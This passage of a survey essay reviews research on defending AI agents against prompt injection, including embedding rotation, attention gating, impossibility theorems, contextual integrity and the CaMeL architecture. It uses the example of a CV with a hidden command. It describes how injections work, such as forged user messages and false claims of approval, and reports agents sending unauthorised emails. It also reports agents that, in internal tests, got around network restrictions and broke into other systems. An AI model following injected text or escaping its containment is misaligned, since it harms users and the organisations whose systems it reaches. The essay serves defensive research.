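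The result for Llama is surprising because a simple classifier could tell that model's instruction tokens from its data tokens without error at the first layer, and the distinction remained clearer in later layers than in the other designs. With ISE, the classifier also started at 100%, but its accuracy dropped in later layers to about the level of the standard model. The rotation does affect behaviour, since the model carried out almost twice as many of the probes in the data when the researchers gave them ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones. But a model can represent where a command came from and still follow it. The training examples had no commands in the data, so they did little to teach the model to ignore such commands.

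All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so none adapted to the rotation. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted ASIDE to a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, which then largely lost the ability to call tools. It completed 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo and almost none in three other agent tests. The paper shares three authors with the ASIDE paper, so a careless adaptation is unlikely to explain the loss. The cause may be the narrow training examples rather than the rotation, since retraining a whole model on short exchanges can damage its other skills.

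### The Inseparability theorem

Pant and colleagues argue that training can't close this gap in a model that processes trusted and untrusted text together. They begin by asking how reliably anyone could tell, from a hidden state alone, whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose the model has only three possible hidden states, A, B and C. Trusted text produces A 98% of the time and B 2% of the time, while untrusted text produces C 98% of the time and B 2% of the time. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences, or ½(0.98 + 0 + 0.98) = 0.98. The source is certain when the state is A or C, but when it is B, a random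 guess is wrong half the time. Since B occurs 2% of the time, the error rate is 1%, which matches the formula.

The formula is a standard result in statistics, so the argument depends on whether the two distributions overlap. They do for embeddings in a standard model, because a word gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. But the later hidden states, which determine what the model does, also depend on the surrounding text and tags. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions of these states overlap, but do not derive it.

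Some researchers argue that complete separation would leave a model unable to process users' text in the same space as its instructions. ASIDE is evidence against this, since its two kinds of embedding are perfectly distinguishable and the model can still read the data. The researchers also cite the distances they measured between hidden states for system prompts and for user messages, but a moderate distance doesn't show that the two overlap. If trusted text always produced an even number between 1 and 1,000 and untrusted text always produced an odd one, the two distributions would look almost identical on such a measure, even though anyone could tell them apart every time.

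The rest of the argument concerns a property that Pant and colleagues call Semantic-Faithful Control. It requires a model to make decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory, with exactly the same probability for any two untrusted texts that have the same meaning. This must hold even if one text is in plain English and the other is in an unusual encoding. Untrusted text influences these decisions through attention's weighted sum. There are endless ways to encode a given meaning, and training can include only finitely many of them. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee the property, and that prompt injection therefore cannot be prevented perfectly.

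However, an assistant that obeyed every injected command, in every encoding, would treat equivalent texts equally without resisting injection. Pant and colleagues partly answer this objection by describing equal treatment as a minimum that any secure agent needs, without claiming that it is enough. If every secure model must have this property, then showing that no model can be guaranteed to have it would be enough for their conclusion.

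But a model can be secure without this property. Suppose the recruiting assistant never follows a command in a CV, scores CVs in plain text, and declines to score any CV in an encoding it can't read. No applicant can direct it, but it still lacks the property because whether it scores a CV depends on the encoding.

The final step of the proof also concludes more than it should. Good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on another encoding, and the proof infers from this that the property fails there. Testing a calculator on a thousand sums doesn't guarantee its answer to the next one, but the calculator may still add every sum correctly, and an engineer might prove that from the circuit. In their discussion, Pant and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the theorem rules out "provable completeness". Even that is more than they have shown, because their argument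 concerns guarantees that come from finite training. It doesn't exclude a proof based on the model's weights, although one is unlikely soon for a large model.

The researchers found no failure of the property in their own test of five kinds of injection on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models refused every time. The injected text changed the length and framing of the refusals, which the researchers acknowledge is not a violation under their strict definition.

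The theorem exempts models with a source label that users can't forge, and Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an early example. But a model can be exempt without being secure, and ASIDE models still obeyed 28.1% of the injections in one test. ASIDE is limited by its finite training examples as much as a standard model is, because rotating a word's embedding marks where the word came from but doesn't force the model to treat it differently.

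The difference from ordinary role tags is also smaller than the paper suggests, because software can stop outsiders from forging those tags too. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) describes how to do this even for Kimi-K2, an open model whose ordinary vocabulary includes five of its tool markers. The encoder finds the shortest way to spell untrusted text without those five tokens. Such a spelling always exists because the vocabulary has a token for every possible byte.

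### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on a different kind of defence, a filter that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They show that no such filter can have all three of the following properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the prompt makes only a small change in the rewritten version.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
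- It makes every prompt safe.

The proof was verified in Lean, a program that checks each logical step, so the theorem is correct. The remaining question is which real filters meet its conditions.

As a simple example, suppose each prompt is a number *x* between 0 and 1, its harm is also *x*, and it is safe if its harm is below 0.5. The filter must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Safe prompts can be arbitrarily close to 0.5, so a continuous filter must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the filter fails to make every prompt safe.

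In this example, a filter can fail at just a single point. Suppose it leaves every number up to 0.5 alone and replaces any larger *x* with 1 − *x*, so 0.9 becomes 0.1 and 0.51 becomes 0.49. This filter is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and makes every prompt safe except 0.5 itself. If the designer sets the threshold a little below the level where real harm begins, a prompt exactly at the threshold does no damage. Bhatt and colleagues also recommend that designers choose a threshold at which the model's behaviour is harmless.

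A further theorem in the paper gives conditions under which a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. This happens where

$$G > \ell\,(K + 1)$$

*G* is how steeply harm rises at the edge of the safe region, and *ℓ* is the fastest rate at which harm changes along the directions in which the filter moves prompts. *K* limits how far apart the filter can push two nearby prompts, relative to their original distance. In the example, *G* and *ℓ* are both 1, so the condition requires 1 > *K* + 1, which is impossible. The condition can hold when prompts vary in more than one way and the filter moves them mostly in directions that hardly affect harm.

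The researchers tested this on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour, which arranged prompts by how indirectly they asked for something unsafe and how much they appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells measured, 66 were unsafe. A smooth filter that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which harm fell fastest left 68 cells unsafe, including all three that the theorem predicted would be. Another filter moved each unsafe prompt up to eight cells to reach a safe one and left none unsafe. The theorem doesn't apply to that filter because the filter isn't continuous. Both filters were calculations on the map and rewrote no real prompts, but the results suggest that much depends on whether a filter is continuous.

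Filters for text have little reason to be continuous. Prompts consist of separate tokens, and invitations to two applicants can differ by a single name. Bhatt and colleagues prove a version for finite sets of prompts that doesn't assume continuity. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter against prompt injection should do this, since Ben's CV should come out the same with or without the hidden line. As a result, any software meant to detect the attack has to examine the CV before the filter does.

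Bhatt and colleagues' theorems do not cover retraining, changes to the model's design, filters that reject a prompt outright, checks on the model's output, or human review. The trilemma is therefore no argument against ASIDE, or even against a simple program that rejects any CV with hidden text.

### Restricting attention

The proofs show that finite training examples alone can't certify how a standard model will treat every possible wording, and that a continuous rewriting filter can't leave every safe prompt unchanged while making every other prompt safe. Neither proof covers a model whose attention handles text differently depending on its source, a design that Pant and colleagues call typed attention. Researchers have built at least two models that partly implement this design.

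In *Heads of Security*, the software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. Every attention head then has a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1, for each combination of the kind of token that is collecting information and the kind it collects from. For a given position, the gates change the attention weights to

$$\alpha_j = \frac{g_j\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_i g_i\,e^{s_i}}$$

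Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the usual score for token *j*, and *g<sub>j</sub>* is the gate for its source. In the earlier two-token example, a gate of 1 for the trusted token and 0.1 for the untrusted one would change their weights from 0.12 and 0.88 to about 0.58 and 0.42, giving the trusted token more influence. Swapping the labels would change the result, which it couldn't do in a standard model.

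A gate of 0.1 makes an attack harder but not impossible. If Ben could find wording that raised the untrusted token's score from 3 to 5.3, its weight would return to 0.88, because *e*<sup>2.3</sup> is about 10, which cancels the gate.

Training changes only the gates. Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 46,080 of them. Shilov and colleagues trained the gates on examples prepared for SecAlign and compared the result with a recent version of SecAlign. They then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to write successful injections. They trained separate attackers against the different versions and tested each attacker on all of them. The table shows the highest success rate any attacker reached.

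| Model | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Testing with trained attackers gives much better evidence than a fixed test, but these attackers may not have been as strong as possible. The attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b had few successes to learn from during training, while the one trained against SecAlign did better. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned less before answering, the highest attack success rate against the gates rose to 36%.

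An attack that used the model's internal calculations also got through. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent 50 rounds tailoring it to the gates. The attack eventually succeeded in half of the test cases, after about three times as much computation as it needed against the undefended model or SecAlign. The researchers state that no finite set of tests can establish security.

When Shilov and colleagues applied Ye and colleagues' role probes to gpt-oss-20b, they found that the gates also made tool output register more clearly as tool output and lowered the Userness of injected commands. This is consistent with role confusion contributing to injection, but it doesn't show that the clearer roles caused the lower success rates.

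Closing the gates reduced Llama's success at ordinary tasks in AgentDyn, another agent test, from 33.7% to 18.3%, although its success in other tests changed little or improved. When asked to summarize emails and report any injections, the gated gpt-oss-20b reported 3.1% of them, compared with 11.0% for the original. A model that pays less attention to a command in Ben's CV is less likely to obey it, but may also be less likely to warn the recruiter.

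Giving each head its own gates matters. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues reduced every head's attention to untrusted text by the same amount. At the strongest setting, which cut the relative weight of untrusted tokens to about 4% of normal, attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded less than 0.4% of the time. But under attack, the agent completed only 22.6% of users' tasks in AgentDojo and 2.7% in AgentDyn. With learned gates, it completed 59.6% in AgentDojo, and attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time.

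*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) describes a blunter restriction. The software assigns each token to one of four rings: the system prompt, the model's own output, the user's text and other permitted content, or untrusted content. The model adds a learned signal for the ring to each token's embedding, much as ISE does. It also subtracts a large amount, the same in every head and layer, from the attention score whenever the user's text or the model's own output attends to untrusted content.

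The redesigned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters obeyed at most 0.03% of the attacks in three test sets unlike the attacks used in training. Two attacks that used full knowledge of the redesigned Llama-3-8B succeeded 1.44% and 1.56% of the time. They succeeded 3.19% and 19.69% of the time against a version with similar training but no rings. When the researchers switched off the attention adjustment in the finished model, ordinary attacks succeeded at least 67% of the time, so most of the model's protection came from that adjustment.

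The experiment behind these near-perfect numbers used labels containing information that real software wouldn't have. In the training examples, the researchers put the planted command in the untrusted ring and the document around it in the permitted ring, so the labels marked exactly which words were the attack. In the recruiting assistant, the software can label the CV only by its source, Ben, so it would have to put the whole CV in the untrusted ring. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that the model suppresses legitimate content in that ring as strongly as an injected command. They tested usefulness with general requests, which didn't measure whether the model could still use a document in the untrusted ring.

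### What a complete barrier would cost

Both designs use soft limits, which reduce the influence of untrusted text without removing it. A hard limit is technically easy, since the mask that hides later tokens already sets some attention weights to exactly zero. If the software masked Ben's CV in the same way from every position that contributes to the assistant's output, nothing he wrote could affect that output, but the assistant would also be unable to score him.

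Masking the CV in only some of the heads would not block the command completely either. A head that could still read the CV might copy part of the command into the hidden state of a trusted position. In the next layer, a head barred from the CV could read that part from there. A designer who wanted a guarantee would have to control every such route.

Separate encoders would do this more cleanly. One network processes trusted instructions, another processes untrusted content, and the two exchange information only through a restricted interface. Pant and colleagues list this design as outside their theorem but don't point to a working example. For the recruiting assistant, one network could read the CV and report only the years of experience, as a number from 0 to 50, and the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about skills. A second network, which never received the CV, would apply the employer's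 rules and decide whom to invite.

Ben's hidden line could not make this assistant forward other applicants' CVs to a stranger, no matter how it was worded, because the interface has no way to express that request. The line could still make the first network report 50 years of experience and so win Ben the interview. A narrower interface would give him less influence, but it would also leave out more of what makes one applicant better than another.

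The interface would also have to carry an email address for the assistant to send invitations, and Ben chooses the address on his CV. If he lists someone else's address, the assistant will write to that person even though it treats every word of the CV as data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises the general problem that even an agent that never follows outside instructions may pass harmful data to its tools.

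## Can instructions always be told apart from data?

Suppose a job applicant emails a recruiter, "please send me the interview questions". If the recruiter has asked an AI assistant to summarize the day's mail, the sentence is data, and the summary should mention that the applicant wants the questions. If the recruiter has asked the assistant to answer the mail, the same sentence is a request, which the assistant might grant, decline or raise with the recruiter. The words, the sender and the role tag are the same in both cases.

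Kariyappa and Suh define the instruction and data parts of a message relative to its context, so no message has a fixed instruction part. For a message *m* in a context *C*, *ψ<sub>I</sub>*(*m*, *C*) is the instruction part, the behaviour the message calls for, and *ψ<sub>D</sub>*(*m*, *C*) is the data part, the content the model processes without acting on it. In their example, the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider's email asks when the next model will be released. If the user wants a summary, the email's instruction part is empty. If the user wants replies sent, the instruction part is a directive to reply with the release date, but the system prompt's rule overrides it.

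One could still defend the distinction between instructions and data by calling the applicant's sentence data both times. It records what the applicant wants, and the assistant has a reason to act on it only because the recruiter asked it to answer the mail. This description is consistent, but it doesn't help much with security, because the data still influences what the assistant sends.

The same problem limits defences that mark text as data inside the model. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tested one such method and found that attacks still succeeded only when the developer had told the model to use the data as instructions, for example by following the steps in a document. The model then carried out those steps with the developer's authority.

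### The case against separation

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating instructions from data misses some attacks and also blocks proper behaviour. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the refund is proper depends on whether the approval is real, which the email's grammar doesn't show. A defence that ignores every claim in the email would refuse the refund even when the approval is real.

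Strong evidence shows that separating instructions from data blocks proper behaviour. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that each include at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. With no attack, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a defence, 10% with a detector called PIGuard and none with ProtectAI's detector. Both detectors had trouble distinguishing helpful instructions from hostile ones.

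To test whether separating instructions from data misses attacks, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, and the other only invited a reply. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing. These scores are unsurprising because the detectors saw only the email, and whether the assistant had permission depended on what the user had said.

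The researchers then gave the emails to Llama-3.3-70B and to Meta-SecAlign, the same model with added training against injection. The table shows how often each sent a reply.

| User's request | Clause in the email | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only read or summarize | Invites a reply | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Only read or summarize | Claims permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply where needed | Invites a reply | 97.3% | 99.7% |
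| Reply where needed | Claims permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim of permission added only three or four percentage points. Both models failed mostly by replying when the user had asked only for a summary, which is more a misjudgement of the user's wishes than a successful deception. Still, the defensive training made that judgement worse. It also made the model worse at flagging suspicious content. When asked to do so in 4,300 emails with human-written injections, Llama flagged 89.8% and Meta-SecAlign 54.6%, though neither obeyed any of the injections.

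### Contextual integrity and three ways to break a norm

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose replacing the distinction between instructions and data with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. For instance, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

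Five parameters describe each flow. For the interview questions, the sender is the person who asks for them, the receiver is whoever would get them, and the subject is the employer, whose information it is. The information type is unreleased interview questions, and the transmission principle is the condition that makes the flow acceptable, such as the recruiter's consent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from what an agent may disclose to what it may do, and describe three ways of getting an agent to break a norm.

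An attacker can misrepresent an information flow by supplying a false value for one of its parameters, such as consent that nobody gave. To test this, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant that ran on the same model and whose user had not authorized any replies. The attacker could read the assistant's system prompt and revise its email after each failure, with up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of them, compared with 0.67% for emails from an earlier dataset. The extra attempts explain only part of the difference, because the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. Its best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

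The assistant's instructions made the attack easier because they told it to send mail without asking the user. The most common successful trick was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as the user's own words. This is a serious weakness, but an ordinary mail system could expose the forgery by checking whether the user had sent the message.

An attacker can also try to change the agent's view of what is legitimate without misrepresenting the facts, for example by arguing that a delay would hurt the user. Emails that did this rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of scenarios. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this figure as exploratory because the automated attacker kept including false claims of consent.

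The last way is to mix flows, so that permission for one request carries over to another. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained a task the assistant was allowed to do and a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not approved. Although nobody was trying to deceive the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider 6 times, GPT-5.4 34 times and GPT-5.2 65 times. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the number fell to 12 for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

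### The impossibility argument

From this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose the applicant's email states that the hiring manager has agreed to release the interview questions. In one possible world the manager did agree, and in another the applicant made it up. If everything the assistant can observe is the same in both worlds, it must send the questions with the same probability *p* in both, so

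$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{obeys the false claim}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the true one}} = 1$$

An assistant that sends the questions 30% of the time when it sees such an email will fall for 30% of the false claims and refuse 70% of the true ones. At least one of the two error rates is always 50% or more.

The proof is correct, but it applies only if two such worlds exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that they exist for any particular system, and that checking facts outside the text can remove the ambiguity. If the assistant can look up the manager's approval in the employer's records, it can tell the two worlds apart, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

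Some checks on a message's origin are easy to build. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system in which every user message carries a cryptographic signature made with that user's secret key. A claim in the message body that an owner approved something confers no authority. A written statement of origin can't replace the signature. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) points out that such a statement is part of the content and that an attacker can forge it like an email header.

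However, knowing who sent a message does not establish that its claims are true. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studied agents that choose between software packages. One package's description falsely claimed that a rival was no longer being developed. The agent chose that package in all 72 test cases, and still chose it in 69 after the researchers attached a valid signature from its publisher. In half of its replies, the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved only who had published the package, not whether the rival was still being developed.

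The employer can also change the norm so that an approval counts only if the manager enters it in the hiring system. It would then be correct to refuse an applicant who truthfully reports a spoken approval. The theorem assumes a fixed norm, so it doesn't rule out this solution. The drawback is that the manager has to record approvals and some applicants have to wait.

The theorem also doesn't account for how much harm each of the two errors does. If the assistant may ask the recruiter, wrongly refusing a request causes a delay of a few minutes, while leaked questions can't be taken back. The argument is strongest for an agent that works alone, has to act quickly and depends on claims that no record could confirm, such as a warning that an important client is about to leave. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy. That is plausible, but it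 is a forecast about how people will use agents.

### Features outside the text

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Microsoft, gives an example of a text whose status depends on who sent it. An email asking for details of a company's planned share sale may be a proper request if it comes from a colleague and an injection if it comes from anyone else. The paper classifies injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories, and lists what a person would need to know to assign each category.

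| Dimension | Categories | Needed besides the injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted | The system's trust policy |
| Fragmentation | One piece or several | Nothing |
| Visibility | Visible or hidden | What the user's screen shows |
| Interpretability | Readable or needing decoding | Nothing |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | Nothing |
| Agent's stored state | Unchanged or changed | What the agent remembers |
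| Topic | Unrelated or related to the task | The user's task |
| Intended effect | Changes actions or only content | The user's task and the available tools |
| Original task | Disrupted or preserved | The user's task |

Only three of the nine depend on the text alone, apart from assumptions about the reader's language and technical skills. Those three describe how an attack is built, but they don't make a text hostile. An encoded or conditional instruction can be harmless, and Ben's hidden line would be no more legitimate in black type. Whether a text is an attack depends on its relation to the user's task and to the authority of its source. The source label isn't enough, since a colleague can be malicious too, and Chang et al. stress that trusting a source doesn't authorize every instruction it contains.

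These features also affect test results. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo in which GPT-5.6 Luna resisted every attack. They had another model rewrite the cases so that each attack stayed on the user's topic, applied only under a stated condition and changed only the content of the agent's work. GPT-5.6 Luna then failed in 7 of the 40. The sample is small, but the model's perfect score clearly depended on the kind of attack.

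### Detectors that allow harmless instructions

A detector can take the user's task into account. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker. The checker's advice to use the active voice is phrased as a command, so many detectors would flag it, even though it is what the user wanted. AlignSentinel instead sorts inputs into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the task, those with one that supports it, and those with no relevant instruction.

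It does this by recording the attention weights between each token in the tool output and each token in the user's request, in every head of every layer. A small neural network processes each pair's weights, averages the results over all pairs and picks a class. Attention from the tool output to the user's request tends to be weaker when the output contains a hostile instruction.

On three small open models, the better of two versions of AlignSentinel wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless tool outputs and missed 2% to 3% of hostile ones, averaged over eight subject areas. On one of those models, Prompt Guard 2 missed at least 70% of the hostile outputs in every area. Attacks adapted to AlignSentinel evaded it slightly more often but were much less effective at steering the model.

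These results show that a detector doesn't need to treat every instruction as an attack. They are less informative about the harder cases, because GPT-4o wrote the examples and the hostile instructions in tool output were meant to pull the model away from the user's task. The benchmark also pairs each request with harmless and hostile outputs, whereas the interview questions example pairs one output with two requests. A false claim that the manager has approved something may contain no conflicting instruction to detect.

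### Authority as the criterion

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines an indirect prompt injection as outside content that attempts to influence a decision its source isn't authorized to determine, whether or not the content is an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which shows $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99. This is an injection whether the buyer tells the agent to pay the larger amount or only states that it is the authorized total. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a lie about the damage would be misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

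This definition covers attacks that a test of grammar would miss. Zhang and colleagues wrote 90 cases and attacked each in up to six ways that aimed at the same harmful result, for example by stating a goal, inventing a rule or misreporting the current situation. Without a defence, attacks that stated a goal succeeded 15.0% of the time on average across five models, and those that misreported the situation succeeded 18.6%. A filter that removes suspected injections cut the first rate to 2.4% but the second only to 12.1%.

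The definition also answers much of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument. An agent can follow a helpful instruction if the user's task lets the instruction's source decide the matter, so it can obey a checkout page's request to log in. A forged approval in an applicant's email fails because the applicant can't consent on the manager's behalf, however the email is worded. An agent can often apply this rule without checking whether the claims it reads are true.

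Louck and colleagues make that last point precise. Let *s* be the verified publisher of a text, *u* the party that a claim in it is about, and *p* the kind of claim. The claim is admissible if

$$s = u \quad\text{or}\quad s \in \mathrm{AUTHORITY}(p)$$

where AUTHORITY(*p*) is the set of parties entitled to make claims of that kind about others. Ben may write that he has five years' experience, but not that Amina has withdrawn, even if she has. In the package tests, a check based on this rule flagged all 72 dishonest descriptions and only 6 of 645 ordinary pairs of listings. It still needs a language model to work out what each sentence claims, and that step can fail. By design, it also admits any lie that a publisher tells about its own product.

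*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that filtering hostile text without limiting authority addresses only a symptom of the problem. But limiting authority requires someone to decide who has authority over what. Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having the user name the deciding source in every case. Even so, two people who independently reviewed the 111 draft cases agreed on whether the user's request settled the disputed decision in only 84.7% of them. Their agreement on the other two parts of the definition was 92.8% and 98.2%.

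Real users give much vaguer instructions. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, users gave an agent authority over one kind of task without listing what that authority excluded, and the agent then received a request outside that scope. Three leading models carried out 30% to 36% of such requests. After the models saw a few legitimate requests from the same sender, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. Experience helps an agent infer what a user meant, but an attacker who can shape the agent's early experience could mislead it.

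The applicant who wants the interview questions clearly has no authority to release them. The recruiter asked the assistant to answer the mail but didn't specify what the reply may contain. Some employers send their questions out in advance, and others would consider that a leak. If this employer has no stated policy, the assistant has to ask or guess.

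## Can software outside the model enforce the boundary?

The employer could decide that applicants never receive interview questions in advance, and have its software block the assistant from opening the file of questions while answering their emails. An applicant might still fool the assistant, but it couldn't open the file to send it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this approach for agents in general. Developers should assume that someone can mislead the model, much as operating system designers assume that any program might be hostile, and use ordinary code to determine which of the model's requests to carry out.

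Security engineers call that code a reference monitor. It can stop only the actions that pass through it, so one gap may be enough for an attacker. Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown machines, but it mistakenly allowed one network command without asking. An injection hidden in a code file could use that command to leak secret keys. During internal training and tests with some safeguards switched off, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions without any outside attacker, using a shared service for downloading software packages, then broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats such cases as failures of implementation, not as proof that containment can't work. That seems fair, but it means developers have to examine every service an agent can reach.

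### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. David C recommends a strict version, in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This would stop Ben's hidden line from making the assistant send anything, but it would also prevent the assistant from inviting deserving applicants.

Developers can avoid this problem by separating the part of the system that reads CVs from the part that sends mail. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

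### How CaMeL works

Willison proposed one such separation in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which adds a program that connects the two models and checks every action. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends the design.

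Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to invite every new applicant with at least five years' experience. The privileged model receives this request and a description of the tools, but no CVs. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
for cv in open_new_cvs():
    facts = ask_quarantined_model(cv, "years of experience, email address")
    if facts.years >= 5:
        send_email(to=facts.address, body=INVITATION)
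```

INVITATION stands for a fixed text that the employer has approved. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one step at a time. It opens Ben's CV and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns a number and an address. The privileged model receives neither the CV nor the quarantined model's answers. If the hidden line contains an instruction to forward the other CVs, the quarantined model has no tool to do so, and nothing it returns can add a step to the program.

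The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. It records that Ben's years of experience and his address came from his CV, and anything computed from them inherits that record. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against that tool's policy and refuses the call if it would break the policy.

| What Ben's hidden line tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
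| Forward every applicant's CV to a stranger | Fails, because the program has no such step |
| Put Amina's details in an email | Fails, because the text of the email is fixed |
| Send Ben's invitation to someone else's address | Works unless a policy restricts the address |
| Report 20 years' experience instead of two | Works, and Ben gets an invitation |

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the protection in the first row "control-flow integrity". Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one.

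The result in the third row depends on how carefully the employer writes the policy. The employer could allow invitations only to the address an applicant registered with. A broader policy that blocked any email that depends on untrusted text would stop the misdirected invitation, but it would also stop every proper one, because the CVs determine who qualifies.

### Security and lost tasks on AgentDojo

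Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated accounts, where a defence has to stop attacks while still letting the agent finish its tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 user tasks and 629 cases that combine a task with an attack, and acknowledges that the attacks are relatively simple.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists CaMeL's published GPT-4o results beside its own results for GPT-4o without a defence. Two other papers reran CaMeL to compare it with their own designs. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran it on the full set of tasks, while *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each on two models.

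| Run | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL on GPT-4o, published results | 53.6% | 0% |
| CaMeL, full rerun in *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL, banking tasks, policy checks off | 66.7% and 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, banking tasks, policy checks on | 37.5% on both models | 0 of 588 |

The last two rows count only the attacked runs that finished. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. The size of that reduction is uncertain, partly because the banking test is small and partly because the full rerun used an adapter that may not have suited CaMeL. *SecureClaw*'s own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks in the same comparison, twice as many as CaMeL.

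The banking results also separate the effect of the two models from that of the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that a sensible program for the user's task would never include, such as a payment when the user wanted only a summary of recent transactions. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text should defeat these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, the attacker could succeed without adding a step to the plan.

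Keeping untrusted text away from the planner failed to protect the system when the task was to follow instructions in a file. For such requests, the planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's text could trigger any action. With the policy checks off, two attacks of a kind the design normally blocks succeeded this way. The recruiter's request to score applicants using the guide in the shared folder could lead to a similar program.

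The published 0% is for GPT-4o. Garby and colleagues discuss two attacks that were counted as successful elsewhere in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, a user told the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's developers consider this outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring program mistook the quotation for a successful attack.

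AgentDojo's fixed attacks are becoming less useful for measuring what CaMeL adds. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence. But the argument for CaMeL doesn't depend only on such scores. The program for the recruiter's request has no step that forwards CVs, so Ben can't get them forwarded by finding better wording.

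### The price of planning ahead

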